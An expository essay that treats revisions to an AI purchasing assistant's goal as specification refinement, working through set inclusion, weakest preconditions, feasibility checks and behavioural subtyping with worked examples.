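# Goal Revision as Specification Refinement

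## Goals as sets of permitted behaviours

A specification states precisely which behaviours of a system are permitted and which are forbidden. Engineers write specifications for programs, computer chips and communication protocols, and then try to prove that what they built conforms. An agent is a system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, and its objective can also serve as a specification if it is stated precisely enough to separate permitted behaviours from forbidden ones. Goal revision is any change to that objective, whether it narrows, loosens or replaces it. A new specification is a refinement of an old one if it can be used in the old one's place. In the simplest case, this means that the old specification already permitted everything the new one permits.

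The idea comes from programming. In the early 1970s computer scientists began to describe writing a program as stepwise refinement, in which the programmer starts with a rough statement of the task and adds detail one design decision at a time. By the end of the decade they were giving the method a mathematical form, which counts a step as correct only if the new program keeps the guarantees of the old one. In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock describe the refined program as at least as good as the original, meaning that it satisfies every specification the original satisfied. The same requirement makes sense for a goal that somebody wants to change.

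### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a company gives a software assistant this goal: when an employee requests an item, either order it from an approved supplier for at most €500 or decline the request. People are already building systems for such errands. The designers of AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, ask how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable when a transaction goes wrong. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a shopper who tells an agent to buy a jacket in a certain colour if the price falls below a threshold. If the user won't be present for a purchase, a detailed mandate sets the rules in advance.

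For one particular request the company's assistant has five options. The company now considers lowering the price cap to €300.

| Option | Cap of €500 | Cap of €300 |
|---|---|---|
| Order from an approved supplier at €200 | permitted | permitted |
| Order from an approved supplier at €400 | permitted | forbidden |
| Order from an approved supplier at €600 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Order from an unapproved supplier at €250 | forbidden | forbidden |
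| Decline | permitted | permitted |

Write S for the set that the old goal permits and S' for the set that the new one permits:

S = {approved €200, approved €400, decline}

S' = {approved €200, decline}

The new goal refines the old one if every member of S' is also a member of S (S' ⊆ S). The two members of S', the approved order at €200 and declining, are both in S, so the new goal is a refinement. The €400 order is in S but not in S', which is allowed because a refinement can remove behaviours but not add them.

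A revision can look stricter and still fail to be a refinement. Suppose the company lowers the cap to €300 and, in the same edit, drops the requirement that the supplier be approved. The permitted set becomes {approved €200, unapproved €250, decline}. The old goal did not permit the unapproved €250 order, and this one counterexample is enough to show that the revision is not a refinement. It also shows the company which order the revision would newly allow.

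Each row of the table summarises a whole course of events. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model an execution as an infinite sequence of states s₀s₁s₂…, in which each state after the first results from one action. They represent a run that ends by repeating its last state for ever. A behaviour, or trace, is such a sequence or a partial sequence that stops early. A goal is then a set of behaviours.

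Abadi and Lamport (1988) studied how to prove that a detailed specification correctly implements a more abstract one in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. Two of their conventions fit the assistant's case. The first is that only externally visible behaviour counts, so the assistant may compare suppliers internally in any sequence, and a revised goal may change that sequence. The second is that repeating a state makes no difference, so waiting ten steps before placing an order is the same behaviour as waiting two. Under these conventions, each row of the table is one behaviour.

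The comparison also needs a shared vocabulary. In Abadi and Lamport's example, one specification gives a register's initial value as the integer −3 and another gives it as a string of bits. Nobody can tell whether the second implements the first until someone says how to read the bits as an integer. Both versions of the assistant's goal refer to the same suppliers and state amounts in euros, so the inclusion is meaningful without a translation.

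### What the inclusion guarantees

A trace property is a requirement that one can judge on each behaviour separately, such as "the assistant never spends more than €500". Like a goal, it is a set P of behaviours. The old goal guarantees P when every behaviour it permits has the property, so that S ⊆ P. Refinement carries all such guarantees over, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose that S' ⊆ S and S ⊆ P, and take any behaviour in S'.
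2. It is in S by the first inclusion and therefore in P by the second, so S' ⊆ P.

Refinement preserves the properties without anyone having to list them first. If the old goal ruled out an accident that no one at the company had thought of, the new goal rules it out too. This is refinement's main advantage over a checklist, which protects only the items on it.

The converse also holds. In *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) prove for transition systems (diagrams of states and the steps between them) that one system's traces are a subset of another's exactly when the first satisfies every trace property that the second satisfies. To prove the converse, they use the second system's trace set as the property. The same argument applies to goals. S guarantees "every behaviour is in S", so if S' preserves all the guarantees of S, it preserves that one, which means that S' ⊆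 S. A revision that fails the inclusion test therefore breaks at least one guarantee of the old goal, but that guarantee may be one that nobody cares about, which is a matter of judgement that the test cannot settle.

Baier and Katoen illustrate the theorem with two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. They delete the transition that gives the second process the resource when both are waiting, so the first process has priority in that case. Deleting a transition cannot create a trace, so the rule against simultaneous use still holds and needs no new proof. Lowering the price cap likewise removes the €400 order from the permitted behaviours and adds none.

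The same relation also applies between what the assistant does and what the goals permit. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, recalls realising that one can express an algorithm's correctness as a more abstract program that the algorithm must implement. Let T be the set of behaviours that the assistant can produce. If T ⊆ S' and S' ⊆ S, then T ⊆ S. Without T ⊆ S', we cannot conclude anything about the assistant from the proof that S' ⊆ S.

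It is doubtful that this first inclusion holds for present agents. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five current language models on 181 web-browsing tasks in which the user changes the request partway through. The models met every requirement in only 28.2% to 43.1% of the tasks. The failures include ordinary mistakes and runs in which the agent never got far enough to receive the revision, so these rates do not measure disobedience to revised goals as such. They do show that a sound revision does not guarantee a compliant agent. The gap between the revised goal and the agent's behaviour widens when training leaves the agent with a goal that differs from the written one.

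### Chains of revisions

Goals usually change more than once. Refinement is transitive, so if S'' ⊆ S' and S' ⊆ S, then S'' ⊆ S. If the company later lowers the cap again, to €150, declining is the only behaviour still permitted. The company need only compare {decline} with the €300 version to know that the €500 version also permitted declining. After any number of revisions, the goal stays within the first version as long as each version refines the one before it.

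Cavalcanti and colleagues point out that transitivity supports stepwise refinement. They also interpret refinement as reducing nondeterminism, meaning the choices that a specification leaves open for later. S' refines S exactly when S ∪ S' = S, which means that every option in S' was already in S. Under the €500 cap, the assistant could pay either €200 or €400, but the €300 cap rules out €400.

So a chain of refinements can narrow a goal but never widen it. Suppose the company lowers the cap from €500 to €300 and then restores it. The restored goal is not a refinement of the €300 version, because it permits the €400 order again, but it is a refinement of the original, because the two are identical. Anyone who claims that a revision permits nothing new therefore has to say which earlier version they are comparing it with.

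In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, then rules out overnight flights, then accepts them if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, and finally asks for nonstop flights only. The second request refines the first. The third does not refine the second, because it readmits some overnight flights, but it still refines the first, which allowed any flight. The fourth refines the third.

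The benchmark's own categories only partly correspond to this. Zhang and colleagues call a revision additive if it adds a constraint and keeps the earlier ones. Such a revision always passes because, if C is the set of behaviours that meet the new constraint, then S' = S ∩ C, which is a subset of S. An override replaces an earlier constraint, either outright ("choose an overnight flight instead") or under some condition. The wording of an override is not enough to tell whether it passes, so someone has to compare S' with S.

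### Safety and liveness

In a sixth behaviour, unlike in the first five, the assistant waits forever, neither ordering nor declining. The goal forbids this because it requires one or the other, but this prohibition differs in kind from the ban on unapproved suppliers.

A safety property says that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider, who credit the distinction to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport, made it exact by looking at partial behaviours:

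- P is a safety property if every behaviour that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that satisfies P.

"Never order from an unapproved supplier" is a safety property, because a violation happens at an identifiable step and no later step can undo it. "Eventually order or decline" is a liveness property, because however long the assistant has waited, it could still do either at the next step. Adding a deadline, as in "Answer within an hour", makes it a safety property, because the violation is clear and irreparable if the hour passes without an answer.

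Alpern and Schneider prove that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their construction applies to the assistant's goal. The safety property is the smallest one that contains S. It consists of S plus the endless wait, because any finite wait could still end in a permitted order or a refusal, so no finite beginning of the endless wait is enough to show a violation. The liveness property contains every behaviour except the endless wait, including the forbidden orders. The only behaviours in both sets are the three in S.

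Refinement preserves both kinds, since both are trace properties, but it preserves only what the old goal required. If the company had written down only the safety half (no order above €500 and none from an unapproved supplier), a new goal that permits nothing except waiting for ever would count as a refinement. Baier and Katoen similarly note that an algorithm that never lets either of their two processes use the resource satisfies the rule against simultaneous use, though nobody would want it.

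The full goal is weak because it lets the assistant decline any request. An assistant that declines everything therefore satisfies S, and the revision that leaves only {decline} passes the test. If the company wants a purchase whenever an approved supplier offers the item within the cap, it has to write that into the goal. The empty set also passes, because it is a subset of S, although no system could satisfy it. Refinement can remove options too. The assistant's ability to place a €400 order is a property of the whole set of behaviours (a hyperproperty), and the lower cap removes it.

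### Checking before the change takes effect

A proof that S' ⊆ S covers every behaviour the new goal permits, whereas a trial of the new goal covers only the requests that happen to come up. The assistant might also do things during a trial that nobody can undo. If someone has already established that no behaviour in S breaks the company's purchasing rules, the proof shows that the same is true of S', without another review.

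*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that changing which goal counts as correct changes the task itself, and calls for an explicit comparison of the two tasks. In *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026), developers fix the conditions for accepting an agent before optimising it. If the requirements legitimately change, developers create a new version of those conditions and report the change separately from improvement under the old version. Otherwise an agent might appear to have improved when only the standard had changed. Separate reporting shows that the standard changed, and a refinement proof also shows that the new standard permits nothing the old one ruled out.

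The price cap is one of the easiest cases, because both versions cover the same requests, use the same words and permit sets small enough to write on one line. Other revisions add actions that were not in the old goal, change the preconditions under which a promise applies, or start from a goal that exists only as a numerical score or in the weights of a neural network. Each of these cases raises the question of when someone can prove that the changed goal permits nothing new.

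## Refinement calculus and cases the old goal did not cover

Suppose the purchasing goal, which has so far applied to every request, now covers only items on an approved list. When an employee requests a listed item, the assistant must either order it from an approved supplier for at most €500 or decline. The company hasn't decided what should happen when an employee requests anything else. It considers two revisions, one in which the assistant declines unlisted items and one in which it buys them from any seller at any price. Both revisions refine the old goal by the standard rules for refining programs, even though the first looks cautious and the second looks reckless.

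Those rules belong to the refinement calculus, a notation and a set of laws for deriving programs from their specifications. Ralph-Johan Back first added specifications to a small programming language by Edsger Dijkstra, and Carroll Morgan and Joe Morris later developed closely related versions. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) presents the Oxford version, which, unlike Back's, allows specifications that no program can satisfy.

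### Weakest preconditions

Dijkstra described a program by the starting states from which one can rely on its result. Let q be a condition on the final state. The weakest precondition wp(S, q) is true in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with q true. Suppose a program pays €400 out of a budget b, and q is the condition that the budget is not overdrawn:

wp(b := b − 400, b ≥ 0) = (b − 400 ≥ 0) = (b ≥ 400)

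For an assignment like this one, the calculation replaces b in q with its new value. The weakest precondition includes every starting state that works. A starting budget of at least €1,000 would also be enough, but that condition excludes some of those states.

The definition requires S to terminate, and to do so in a state that satisfies q. If S might run forever from some starting state, then wp(S, q) is false there for every q, even the condition "true", which every final state satisfies.

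A specification statement has the form w:[pre, post]. It describes a program that starts in any state satisfying pre and finishes in a state satisfying post, changing only the variables in w. The list w is the frame. For the assistant, let L be the list of approved items, let *item* be what the employee requested, and let r be the result, which is one of the five options in the earlier table. The old goal is then

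S = r:[item ∈ L, r ∈ A], where A = {approved €200, approved €400, decline}

Only r is in the frame, so the assistant may choose the result but may not change what the employee asked for.

Morgan and colleagues' central step is to give such a statement a weakest precondition of its own, as if it were already a program:

wp(w:[pre, post], q) = pre ∧ (∀w. post ⇒ q)

The first part ensures that the program finishes. The second part ensures that q holds whichever permitted result the program picks. (The full definition has extra notation for postconditions that mention initial values.) For the old goal this gives:

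| Condition q on the result | wp(S, q) |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives some answer | item ∈ L |
| It does not order from an unapproved supplier | item ∈ L |
| It spends at most €300 | false |
| It declines | false |

Nobody can rely on spending staying at or below €300, because A includes the €400 order. When the item is not in L, nobody can rely on anything.

### Two rules for revising a goal

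S' refines S, written S ⊑ S', if wp(S, q) ⇒ wp(S', q) for every condition q. In other words, if S guarantees a result from some starting state, so does S'. Morgan and colleagues prove that a program meets a specification exactly when it refines the corresponding specification statement. They also rely on a standard theorem that replacing a fragment of a program with a refinement of that fragment produces a refinement of the whole program.

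It would be impractical to test every q. For most revisions two rules are enough:

- **Weaken the precondition.** w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre', post] if pre ⇒ pre'.
- **Strengthen the postcondition.** w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, post'] if pre ∧ post' ⇒ post, where pre refers to the starting state.

A weaker precondition covers more cases. A stronger postcondition allows fewer results, and it needs to be stronger only in the cases that the old precondition covered. Morgan and colleagues give an example of an acceptable replacement program that makes both changes. The old program halves a number if it is even or divides it by three if it is a multiple of three. The new program halves even numbers and divides all others by three, discarding any remainder. For 6, the old program could produce 3 or 2, while the new one always produces 3. For 7, the old program might never finish, while the new one produces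 2.

Lowering the price cap strengthens the postcondition, because every result in {approved €200, decline} is also in A. Adding desks to the list L weakens the precondition, so it is also a refinement, even though the assistant may now buy something the old goal did not cover. Taking laptops off the list is not a refinement, because the new goal no longer guarantees an answer to every laptop request. A company that wants the assistant to stop buying laptops should leave them on the list and add "if the item is a laptop, decline" to the postcondition, which is a refinement.

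Boiten's *Introducing extra operations in refinement* explains why the definition cannot ignore cases that a revision drops. Suppose a revision had to respect the old goal only in the cases that both versions cover. The company could take laptops off the list, and that would pass because only the old version would cover them. It could then put laptops back with permission to buy them from anyone, and that would pass too, because the previous version had no rule about laptops. Each revision would pass, but together they would remove the rule that laptops come from approved suppliers, so refinement would no longer be transitive.

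### Declining unlisted items and buying them from anyone

Call the declining revision D and the buying revision B:

D = r:[true, (item ∈ L ∧ r ∈ A) ∨ (item ∉ L ∧ r = decline)]

B = r:[true, (item ∈ L ∧ r ∈ A) ∨ (item ∉ L ∧ r ≠ decline)]

Both have the precondition "true", so they cover every request. For an unlisted item, B permits all four kinds of order in the table, including the €600 order and the order from an unapproved supplier. The same two steps prove that each revision refines S:

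1. Keep the precondition item ∈ L and put in the new postcondition. When the item is in L, the half of the postcondition about unlisted items is false, so r must be in A. The rule for strengthening the postcondition applies.
2. Weaken the precondition from item ∈ L to true.

The definition gives the same answer directly. For a listed item, S, D and B all permit exactly the results in A. For an unlisted item, wp(S, q) is false whatever q is, and a false statement implies anything. The old goal guaranteed nothing about unlisted items, so the new goal cannot break a guarantee about them.

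The calculus calls a program that guarantees nothing anywhere abort, written as the specification statement w:[false, true]. Every specification refines abort, and S is equivalent to abort for unlisted items. Morgan and colleagues illustrate this with a specification that requires n to have some difficult property, but only if n starts out both below and above zero. No number is both, so the assignment n := 17 refines the specification.

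Cavalcanti and colleagues show a benign use of this freedom. Their old specification covers adding an element to a set only when the element is not already there. The revision covers the remaining case by leaving the set unchanged and reporting "AlreadyMember". Programmers often make this kind of improvement. But the same two rules would also accept a revision that empties the set whenever the element is already in it.

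It may seem that B contradicts the idea that a refinement permits nothing new. It doesn't, provided that one counts everything in the uncovered cases as permitted:

| Request | Old goal S | Declining revision D | Buying revision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item on the list | A | A | A |
| Item not on the list | any result, or no answer at all | decline | any of the four orders |

Each revision's entry is a subset of the entry for S in the same row, so both narrow the goal, but they do so in opposite directions, and neither D nor B refines the other. When people say "only narrowing," they usually assume that an assistant permitted to buy listed items may not buy anything else, but under the calculus it may.

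The convention makes sense for a component whose users know its terms. Morgan and colleagues discuss a square-root operation on whole numbers whose implementer may assume that the input is a perfect square. Callers who send only perfect squares never see what the operation does with 3, so the implementer can change that behaviour without harming them. The company's employees, however, ask for whatever they need, and the company pays for whatever the assistant buys. Unless something outside the assistant filters the requests, the uncovered case will occur, and a proof that B refines S will not protect the company when it does. Assume-guarantee contracts make this dependence on the assistant's surroundings explicit.

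"Any result" also has to include never answering. In *Six theories of operation refinement for partial relation semantics*, Deutsch, Henson and Reeves show why for Z, a specification language that describes an operation by relating the states before and after it. The usual theory adds a special "undefined" value to the possible states. Without it, a specification that requires some answer, no matter which, becomes indistinguishable from one that requires nothing. A revision could then drop the duty to answer laptop requests and still count as a refinement.

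### When an operation cannot occur outside its precondition

*Guards, Preconditions, and Refinement in Z* (Miarka, Boiten and Derrick, 2000) describes two ways that specifiers read preconditions in Z. In the traditional interpretation, applying an operation outside its precondition may have any result. In the guarded or blocking interpretation, the operation cannot take place there. A specifier needs the blocking interpretation to describe a vending machine that does not respond to its buttons when it has no coin in it.

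Under the blocking interpretation a revision may reduce the choice of results, but it has to leave the precondition as it was. D and B both fail, because each of them answers requests that the old goal did not allow the assistant to answer. Adding desks to the list fails as well:

| Revision | Anything may happen outside the precondition | The operation cannot occur outside the precondition |
|---|---|---|
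| Lower the cap to €300 | refines S | refines S |
| Add desks to the list | refines S | does not refine S |
| Decline unlisted items | refines S | does not refine S |
| Buy unlisted items from anyone | refines S | does not refine S |
| Take laptops off the list | does not refine S | does not refine S |

Deutsch, Henson and Reeves prove in *Results on Formal Stepwise Design in Z* that both columns are inclusion tests. They treat a specification as the set of its implementations, where an implementation is a function that accepts every starting state. A new specification refines an old one if every implementation of the new one also implements the old one. An implementation of S may do anything with an unlisted item in the traditional version, but must abort in the blocking version.

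The blocking interpretation is closer to the everyday idea of narrowing, and it rules out the reckless revision. It also rules out the harmless one, because a polite refusal still counts as an answer. A looser variant, which Boiten calls trace refinement, requires only that the new system do nothing the old one could not have done. Taking laptops off the list would pass under this variant, but so would a revised assistant that never responds.

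Miarka and colleagues combine the two interpretations by giving each operation a guard as well as a precondition. The operation cannot take place if the guard is false, but if the guard is true and the precondition is false, the specifier has left the effect open. The company could write a guard that excludes prohibited items, such as weapons, and keep the approved list as the precondition. A revision could then settle whether the assistant may buy an office plant, which is on neither list, but a revision that let it buy weapons would not be a valid refinement.

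The company can get much the same protection under the traditional interpretation by writing down the missing case, as D does. Once D is in force, B fails against it, because D guarantees that the assistant declines an unlisted item and B permits an order from an unapproved supplier. B would still pass against S, so a reviewer who compared it with the original goal instead of the current one would accept it.

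### Contradictory goals and the feasibility check

Suppose one department submits D and another submits B. Both pass the refinement test, and an administrator adopts both by joining the two postconditions with "and". For a listed item they agree. For an unlisted item the assistant must decline and must not decline. Once one removes the impossible combination, what remains is

M = r:[true, item ∈ L ∧ r ∈ A]

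M passes both rules because its postcondition implies r ∈ A and its precondition is weaker than the old one. But no assistant can satisfy it, because when an employee asks for an unlisted item, M requires the item to be on the list in the final state, and the assistant may not change the item or the list.

The extreme case is the specification w:[true, false], which Morgan and colleagues call a miracle. It requires a program to start in any state and finish in one that satisfies false, which no state does. Since false implies every q, the miracle's weakest precondition is true for every q, so it refines every specification. At the other end of the refinement order is abort, which every specification refines. Dijkstra had excluded miracles from his programming language by requiring that wp(S, false) = false for every executable program S. M breaks this law for exactly the unlisted items, because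 wp(M, false) = (item ∉ L).

To catch such goals, someone has to check feasibility separately. A specification w:[pre, post] is feasible if

pre ⇒ ∃w. post

This means that in every starting state the precondition covers, the variables in the frame can take values that make the postcondition true. (Any initial values mentioned in the postcondition are the values in that starting state.) D passes, since r = decline works for any unlisted item. B also passes, since r can be any of the four orders. M fails because ∃r. (item ∈ L ∧ r ∈ A) must hold for every request, and it is false when an employee requests an unlisted item.

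Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave this check out of their rules, which makes the rules simpler to apply. Contradictions often arise by accident during a derivation. In one of their examples, a programmer has to set x to 0 and decides that the last step will be x := y. The remaining task is to make y equal to 0 while changing only x, which is impossible unless y was already 0. The rules allow the step, but the programmer can never turn the remaining task into executable code, so the mistake is discovered later and does no damage. Other methods test earlier: VDM, an older specification method, has an implementability test, and Event-B, a modelling notation, requires a feasibility proof for each event.

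Morgan and colleagues rely on a safeguard: a developer who tries to derive code step by step from an infeasible specification gets stuck. An organisation that revises the goal of an existing agent lacks this safeguard, because nobody derives the assistant's code from M. The assistant is already running, and when an unlisted request arrives it will do something, even if it only waits. Whatever it does violates M, so the proof that M refines S does not guarantee anything about its behaviour. The organisation therefore needs to check that a goal of this kind is feasible before the revision takes effect.

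Z avoids miracles but can hide conflicts. A Z specification is a single condition, and its precondition is that some result satisfies the condition. If the administrator wrote the merged goal in this form, its precondition would be ∃r. (item ∈ L ∧ r ∈ A), which reduces to item ∈ L. The merged goal would be S again, which is feasible, but it would drop the two departments' conflicting decisions about unlisted items without warning.

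How two specifications are merged also matters. The traditional calculus has a conjunction operator that is meant to produce the least demanding specification that refines both parts. By definition, the combination guarantees a postcondition q exactly when at least one part guarantees q by itself. Yang and Reddy (2000), in *On the Semantics of Refinement Calculi*, object that this loses guarantees that follow only from both parts together. In their example, any program that meets both "finish with n ≥ 0" and "finish with n ≤ 0" must finish with n = 0, yet the traditional combination does not guarantee this. If the next step has n = 0 as its precondition, the whole sequence becomes equivalent to abort.

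Yang and Reddy's alternative treats a specification as the set of commands that satisfy it, so combining two specifications means keeping the commands in both sets. In the assistant's case, neither D nor B alone guarantees "false", so their traditional conjunction obeys Dijkstra's law and looks free of miracles, although no assistant can satisfy both. With sets, the only commands in common are partial ones that never run on unlisted items, so the conflict is visible. Partial commands also explain miracles in general, because a command that never has to start cannot produce a wrong result.

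A feasibility check can find only the obstacles that the specification describes. Suppose the company wants the assistant to stop declining and to buy every listed item at €200:

r:[item ∈ L, r = approved €200]

This refines S, and it passes the feasibility check because "approved €200" is a possible value of r. But if no approved supplier sells the item at that price, the assistant still cannot comply. To detect this, the company has to include the set of available offers in the state, leave it out of the frame, and require every order to be among the offers. The check then fails for any request where the €200 offer is missing. Restricting the precondition to requests where the offer exists would make the goal feasible, but the goal would no longer refine S, which also guaranteed an answer to other requests. The company can keep the goal feasible and still refine S by having the assistant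 place the €200 order when the offer exists and decline when it doesn't.

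## Behavioural subtyping and goals that add new actions

Suppose the company gives the purchasing assistant a new action, cancelling an order. The rules for handling requests don't change, so comparing the old and new versions of those rules reveals no problem. But until now the assistant could not cancel an order after placing it, and people may have made plans on that basis. The new goal refines the old one only if the old goal did not guarantee that orders would stay placed.

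Computer scientists met this problem in object-oriented programming, where a program consists of objects. Each object holds data that the rest of the program can read or change only by calling the object's methods. An object's type specifies what values the data can take and what each method does. If a programmer declares S a subtype of T, the program may use an object of type S wherever it expects one of type T. In the assistant's case, the data is the list of placed orders, the methods are the assistant's actions, the old goal is the supertype T, and the revised goal is the proposed subtype S.

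### Liskov and Wing's conditions

A compiler can check that the methods of two types take and return the same kinds of value, but *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) showed that this is not enough to make one type a safe substitute for the other. A stack returns the element added last, while a queue returns the one that has waited longest. Both can have *put* and *get* methods of the same form, so a compiler could accept a queue in place of a stack, and a program that relied on getting the latest element back would go wrong.

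Liskov and Wing therefore require that any safety property one can prove about T's objects from T's specification also be true of S's objects. The requirement covers the results of individual method calls as well as invariants, which are true in every state, and history properties, which relate any earlier state to any later one.

Their main example compares a stack with a bag, which is a collection of numbers with a maximum size. The bag's *get* method removes an arbitrary element, and the stack's *pop* removes the most recently added one. To prove that the stack is a subtype of the bag, a programmer first supplies an abstraction function, which maps each stack to a bag by discarding the order of its elements. For example, it maps the stack [3, 5, 3] with a limit of 10 to the bag {3, 3, 5} with the same limit. Different stacks may map to the same bag, but every legal stack must map to a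 legal bag. The remaining conditions use this function to compare the two types.

Each of the bag's methods needs a counterpart in the stack. As in the refinement calculus, the counterpart may have a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition. *Pop* is a valid counterpart to *get* because the most recently added element is one of those that *get* could have removed. The counterpart also must not signal an error that is missing from the bag's specification, since a caller would not be prepared for it.

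Liskov and Wing's postcondition rule is slightly stricter than the one in the refinement calculus, because the new postcondition must imply the old one in every case, including cases that the old precondition left out. Of the two revisions for unlisted items, the declining revision D passes because declining is in A, the set of results that the old goal allowed for listed items. The buying revision B fails because a €600 order is not in A. But B would have passed if the company had worded the old postcondition as "if the item is on the list, the result is in A", which means the same thing in the refinement calculus.

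The stack's invariant must also imply the bag's. It does, because both types have the same invariant, that the collection never exceeds its maximum size. For the assistant, "no placed order costs more than €300" implies "no placed order costs more than €500", so the lower cap also meets this condition.

Liskov and Wing also require objects to be created in a state that satisfies the invariant. But a revised assistant isn't a new object, because it takes over the existing order list. If that list contains a €400 order on the day of the change, the €300 invariant is already false, and a proof that every action preserves it doesn't show that it holds. The company can avoid this by applying the lower cap only to new orders.

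The last condition concerns the history constraint, a clause in which the specifier writes down the history properties that every subtype must keep. For the bag it is

bound_ρ = bound_ψ

where ρ is any state and ψ is any later one. The subtype's constraint must imply the supertype's, and every method of the subtype that changes the object must satisfy it, including methods that the supertype lacks. Liskov and Wing's stack has one such method, *swap_top*, which replaces the top element. It changes the contents but leaves the limit alone, so the stack is still a subtype of the bag.

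### Sets that shrink and pairs that change

Some additions fail. Liskov and Wing describe a *fat_set*, a set of integers with a method for inserting elements but none for deleting them. Its history constraint is

∀i. i ∈ s_ρ ⇒ i ∈ s_ψ

Under the constraint of *fat_set*, an integer that is in the set stays in it. An ordinary set of integers, *intset*, has insert and delete methods. Its own constraint is "true", which does not imply the constraint of *fat_set*, so *intset* is not a subtype of *fat_set*. Earlier subtype rules by Pierre America, Bertrand Meyer and Elspeth Cusack would have accepted it as one, because they did not cover the effect of added methods that change an object.

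*Fat_set* isn't a subtype of *intset* either, because a subtype must provide all the supertype's methods and *fat_set* has no delete method. A revision that adds deletion and a later one that removes it can therefore both fail the subtype test, even though together they restore the original.

Some new ways of changing an object cause no trouble. An immutable pair has methods for reading its two elements and none for changing them. Liskov and Wing accept as a subtype a triple whose third element can change, because nobody who reads only the first two elements will notice, but a pair whose first element can change is not a subtype, because anyone reading that element will see the difference.

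No method of *fat_set* removes an element, but users may not infer from this that elements stay. Liskov and Wing call this inference the history rule and forbid it in *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints* (1999), because a subtype may add methods that the user has never seen. Users may rely only on what the history constraint states or implies, so the specifier has to write it down and make it strong enough for their needs.

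### Explaining a new method through old ones

The 1994 paper also contains a definition of subtyping that needs no written constraint. Instead, the programmer explains each new method by giving a program, made of calls to the old methods, that would have had the same effect. For *swap_top* the explanation is

s.swap_top(i) = s.pop(); s.push(i)

The two sides need to agree only after the abstraction function translates the result into the supertype's terms. A method that only reads the object, or changes state that isn't part of the supertype, has the empty program as its explanation. *Intset*'s delete method has no explanation, because no series of insertions removes an element.

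If every new method has an explanation, the object changes only in ways the old methods could have produced. Every history property provable from the old methods therefore still holds, even if nobody wrote it down, and users can apply the history rule again.

The drawback is a stricter condition on existing methods, whose preconditions must now stay the same. Liskov and Wing give the example of a window on a screen whose *move* method accepts only movements up and to the right. From that precondition one can prove that the window never moves left. A revised *move* that accepts any direction has a weaker precondition and satisfies the ordinary rule, but it lets the window move left. Similarly, adding desks to the assistant's approved list fails under the explanation definition, because the old goal let people infer that the assistant would never order a desk. Declining unlisted items also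 fails, even though a refusal leaves the order list unchanged.

Liskov and Wing prefer constraints, which are simpler to check and let the specifier decide which history properties matter, but the specifier may leave one out. In their example, the only constraint on *fat_set* is that its size never falls. A method that swapped one element for another would satisfy this constraint, so users could no longer conclude that a particular element stays in the set. The explanation definition would reject that method, since insertions alone cannot reproduce its effect. That definition is therefore useful for reviewing goals even where the constraint decides whether a revision is acceptable. If a new action has no explanation, reviewers should ask which old guarantee it might break and whether anybody relies on it.

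### Adding a "cancel order" action

Let *placed* be the set of order numbers on the assistant's list. The old goal has a *request* action, which adds at most one order, and a *report* action, which displays the list. It also has the history constraint "a placed order stays placed":

∀o. o ∈ placed_ρ ⇒ o ∈ placed_ψ

The revised goal keeps both actions and adds *cancel(o)*. Its precondition is that o is in *placed*, and its postcondition is that *placed* has lost o and is otherwise unchanged. The conditions give these results:

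1. *Request* and *report* have the same preconditions and postconditions as before, so they pass.
2. Cancelling one order cannot raise the price of another, so the invariant that no placed order costs more than €500 still holds.
3. Start with *placed* = {41, 42} and cancel order 41. The result is {42}, so order 41 is in the earlier state and missing from the later one. The history constraint fails.

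The revision also fails under the explanation definition, because *request* and *report* never remove an order. The company cannot fix this by deleting the constraint from the new goal, because the new goal would then be in the same position as *intset*.

The failure matters to anyone who planned around the old goal. Suppose an office manager sees on the list that a new desk is on order and gives away an employee's old desk. A colleague then cancels the order. The employee now has no desk, even though every request followed the rules and the manager reasoned correctly from the old goal.

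When a revision adds abilities, the company has to check each old action and also test each new action against the old goal's invariants and history constraints. It must first find those constraints, which is harder, because some guarantees hold only as long as no action can break them. For example, nobody at the company may have written "a placed order stays placed" while the assistant had no way to cancel an order.

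A related action that attaches a delivery note to an order passes, because the old goal doesn't record the note, just as it wouldn't record the triple's third element. But by the same reasoning, an action that leaves order 41 on the list and sets a new field to "cancelled" would also pass. If the abstraction function ignores that field, the order still counts as placed in the old goal's terms, although no desk will arrive. The proof covers only what the old goal records, which may omit things people care about.

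Liskov and Wing's restriction to safety properties also leaves out guarantees such as "every order eventually arrives". An action that postpones a delivery by a week satisfies "a placed order stays placed" every time the assistant uses it, but if the assistant can use it without limit, the desk may never arrive.

A company that expects to need cancellations can write the original goal to allow them. In their 1999 paper, Liskov and Wing do this with a *varying_bag*, whose bound may or may not change. Both the ordinary bag and a *flexible_bag* with a method for changing the bound are subtypes of it. Similarly, the company could promise from the start only that an order stays placed once the supplier has confirmed it. Both an assistant that never cancels and one that cancels only unconfirmed orders would refine this goal. The drawback is that the office manager must wait for the confirmation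 before giving the old desk away. This works only for changes that the company anticipates, and rewriting the original promise afterwards would itself be a revision to check.

### Strong and weak behavioural subtyping

Liskov and Wing's relation is now known as strong behavioural subtyping. Krishna Dhara and Gary Leavens developed a weaker version for objects that can change. *Strong vs. Weak Behavioral Subtyping*, a section of a specification-language manual, explains that the two differ only in how a subtype inherits history constraints. The supertype's constraints apply to every method of a strong subtype, but only to the inherited methods of a weak one.

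| Revision | Weak subtyping | Strong subtyping, by constraint | Strong subtyping, by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap to €300 for new orders | passes | passes | passes |
| Add desks to the approved list | passes | passes | fails |
| Add delivery notes | passes | passes | passes |
| Add "cancel order" | passes | fails | fails |

The constraint in the table is "a placed order stays placed". The cancellation revision passes under weak subtyping because *cancel* is a new action and *request* still obeys the constraint.

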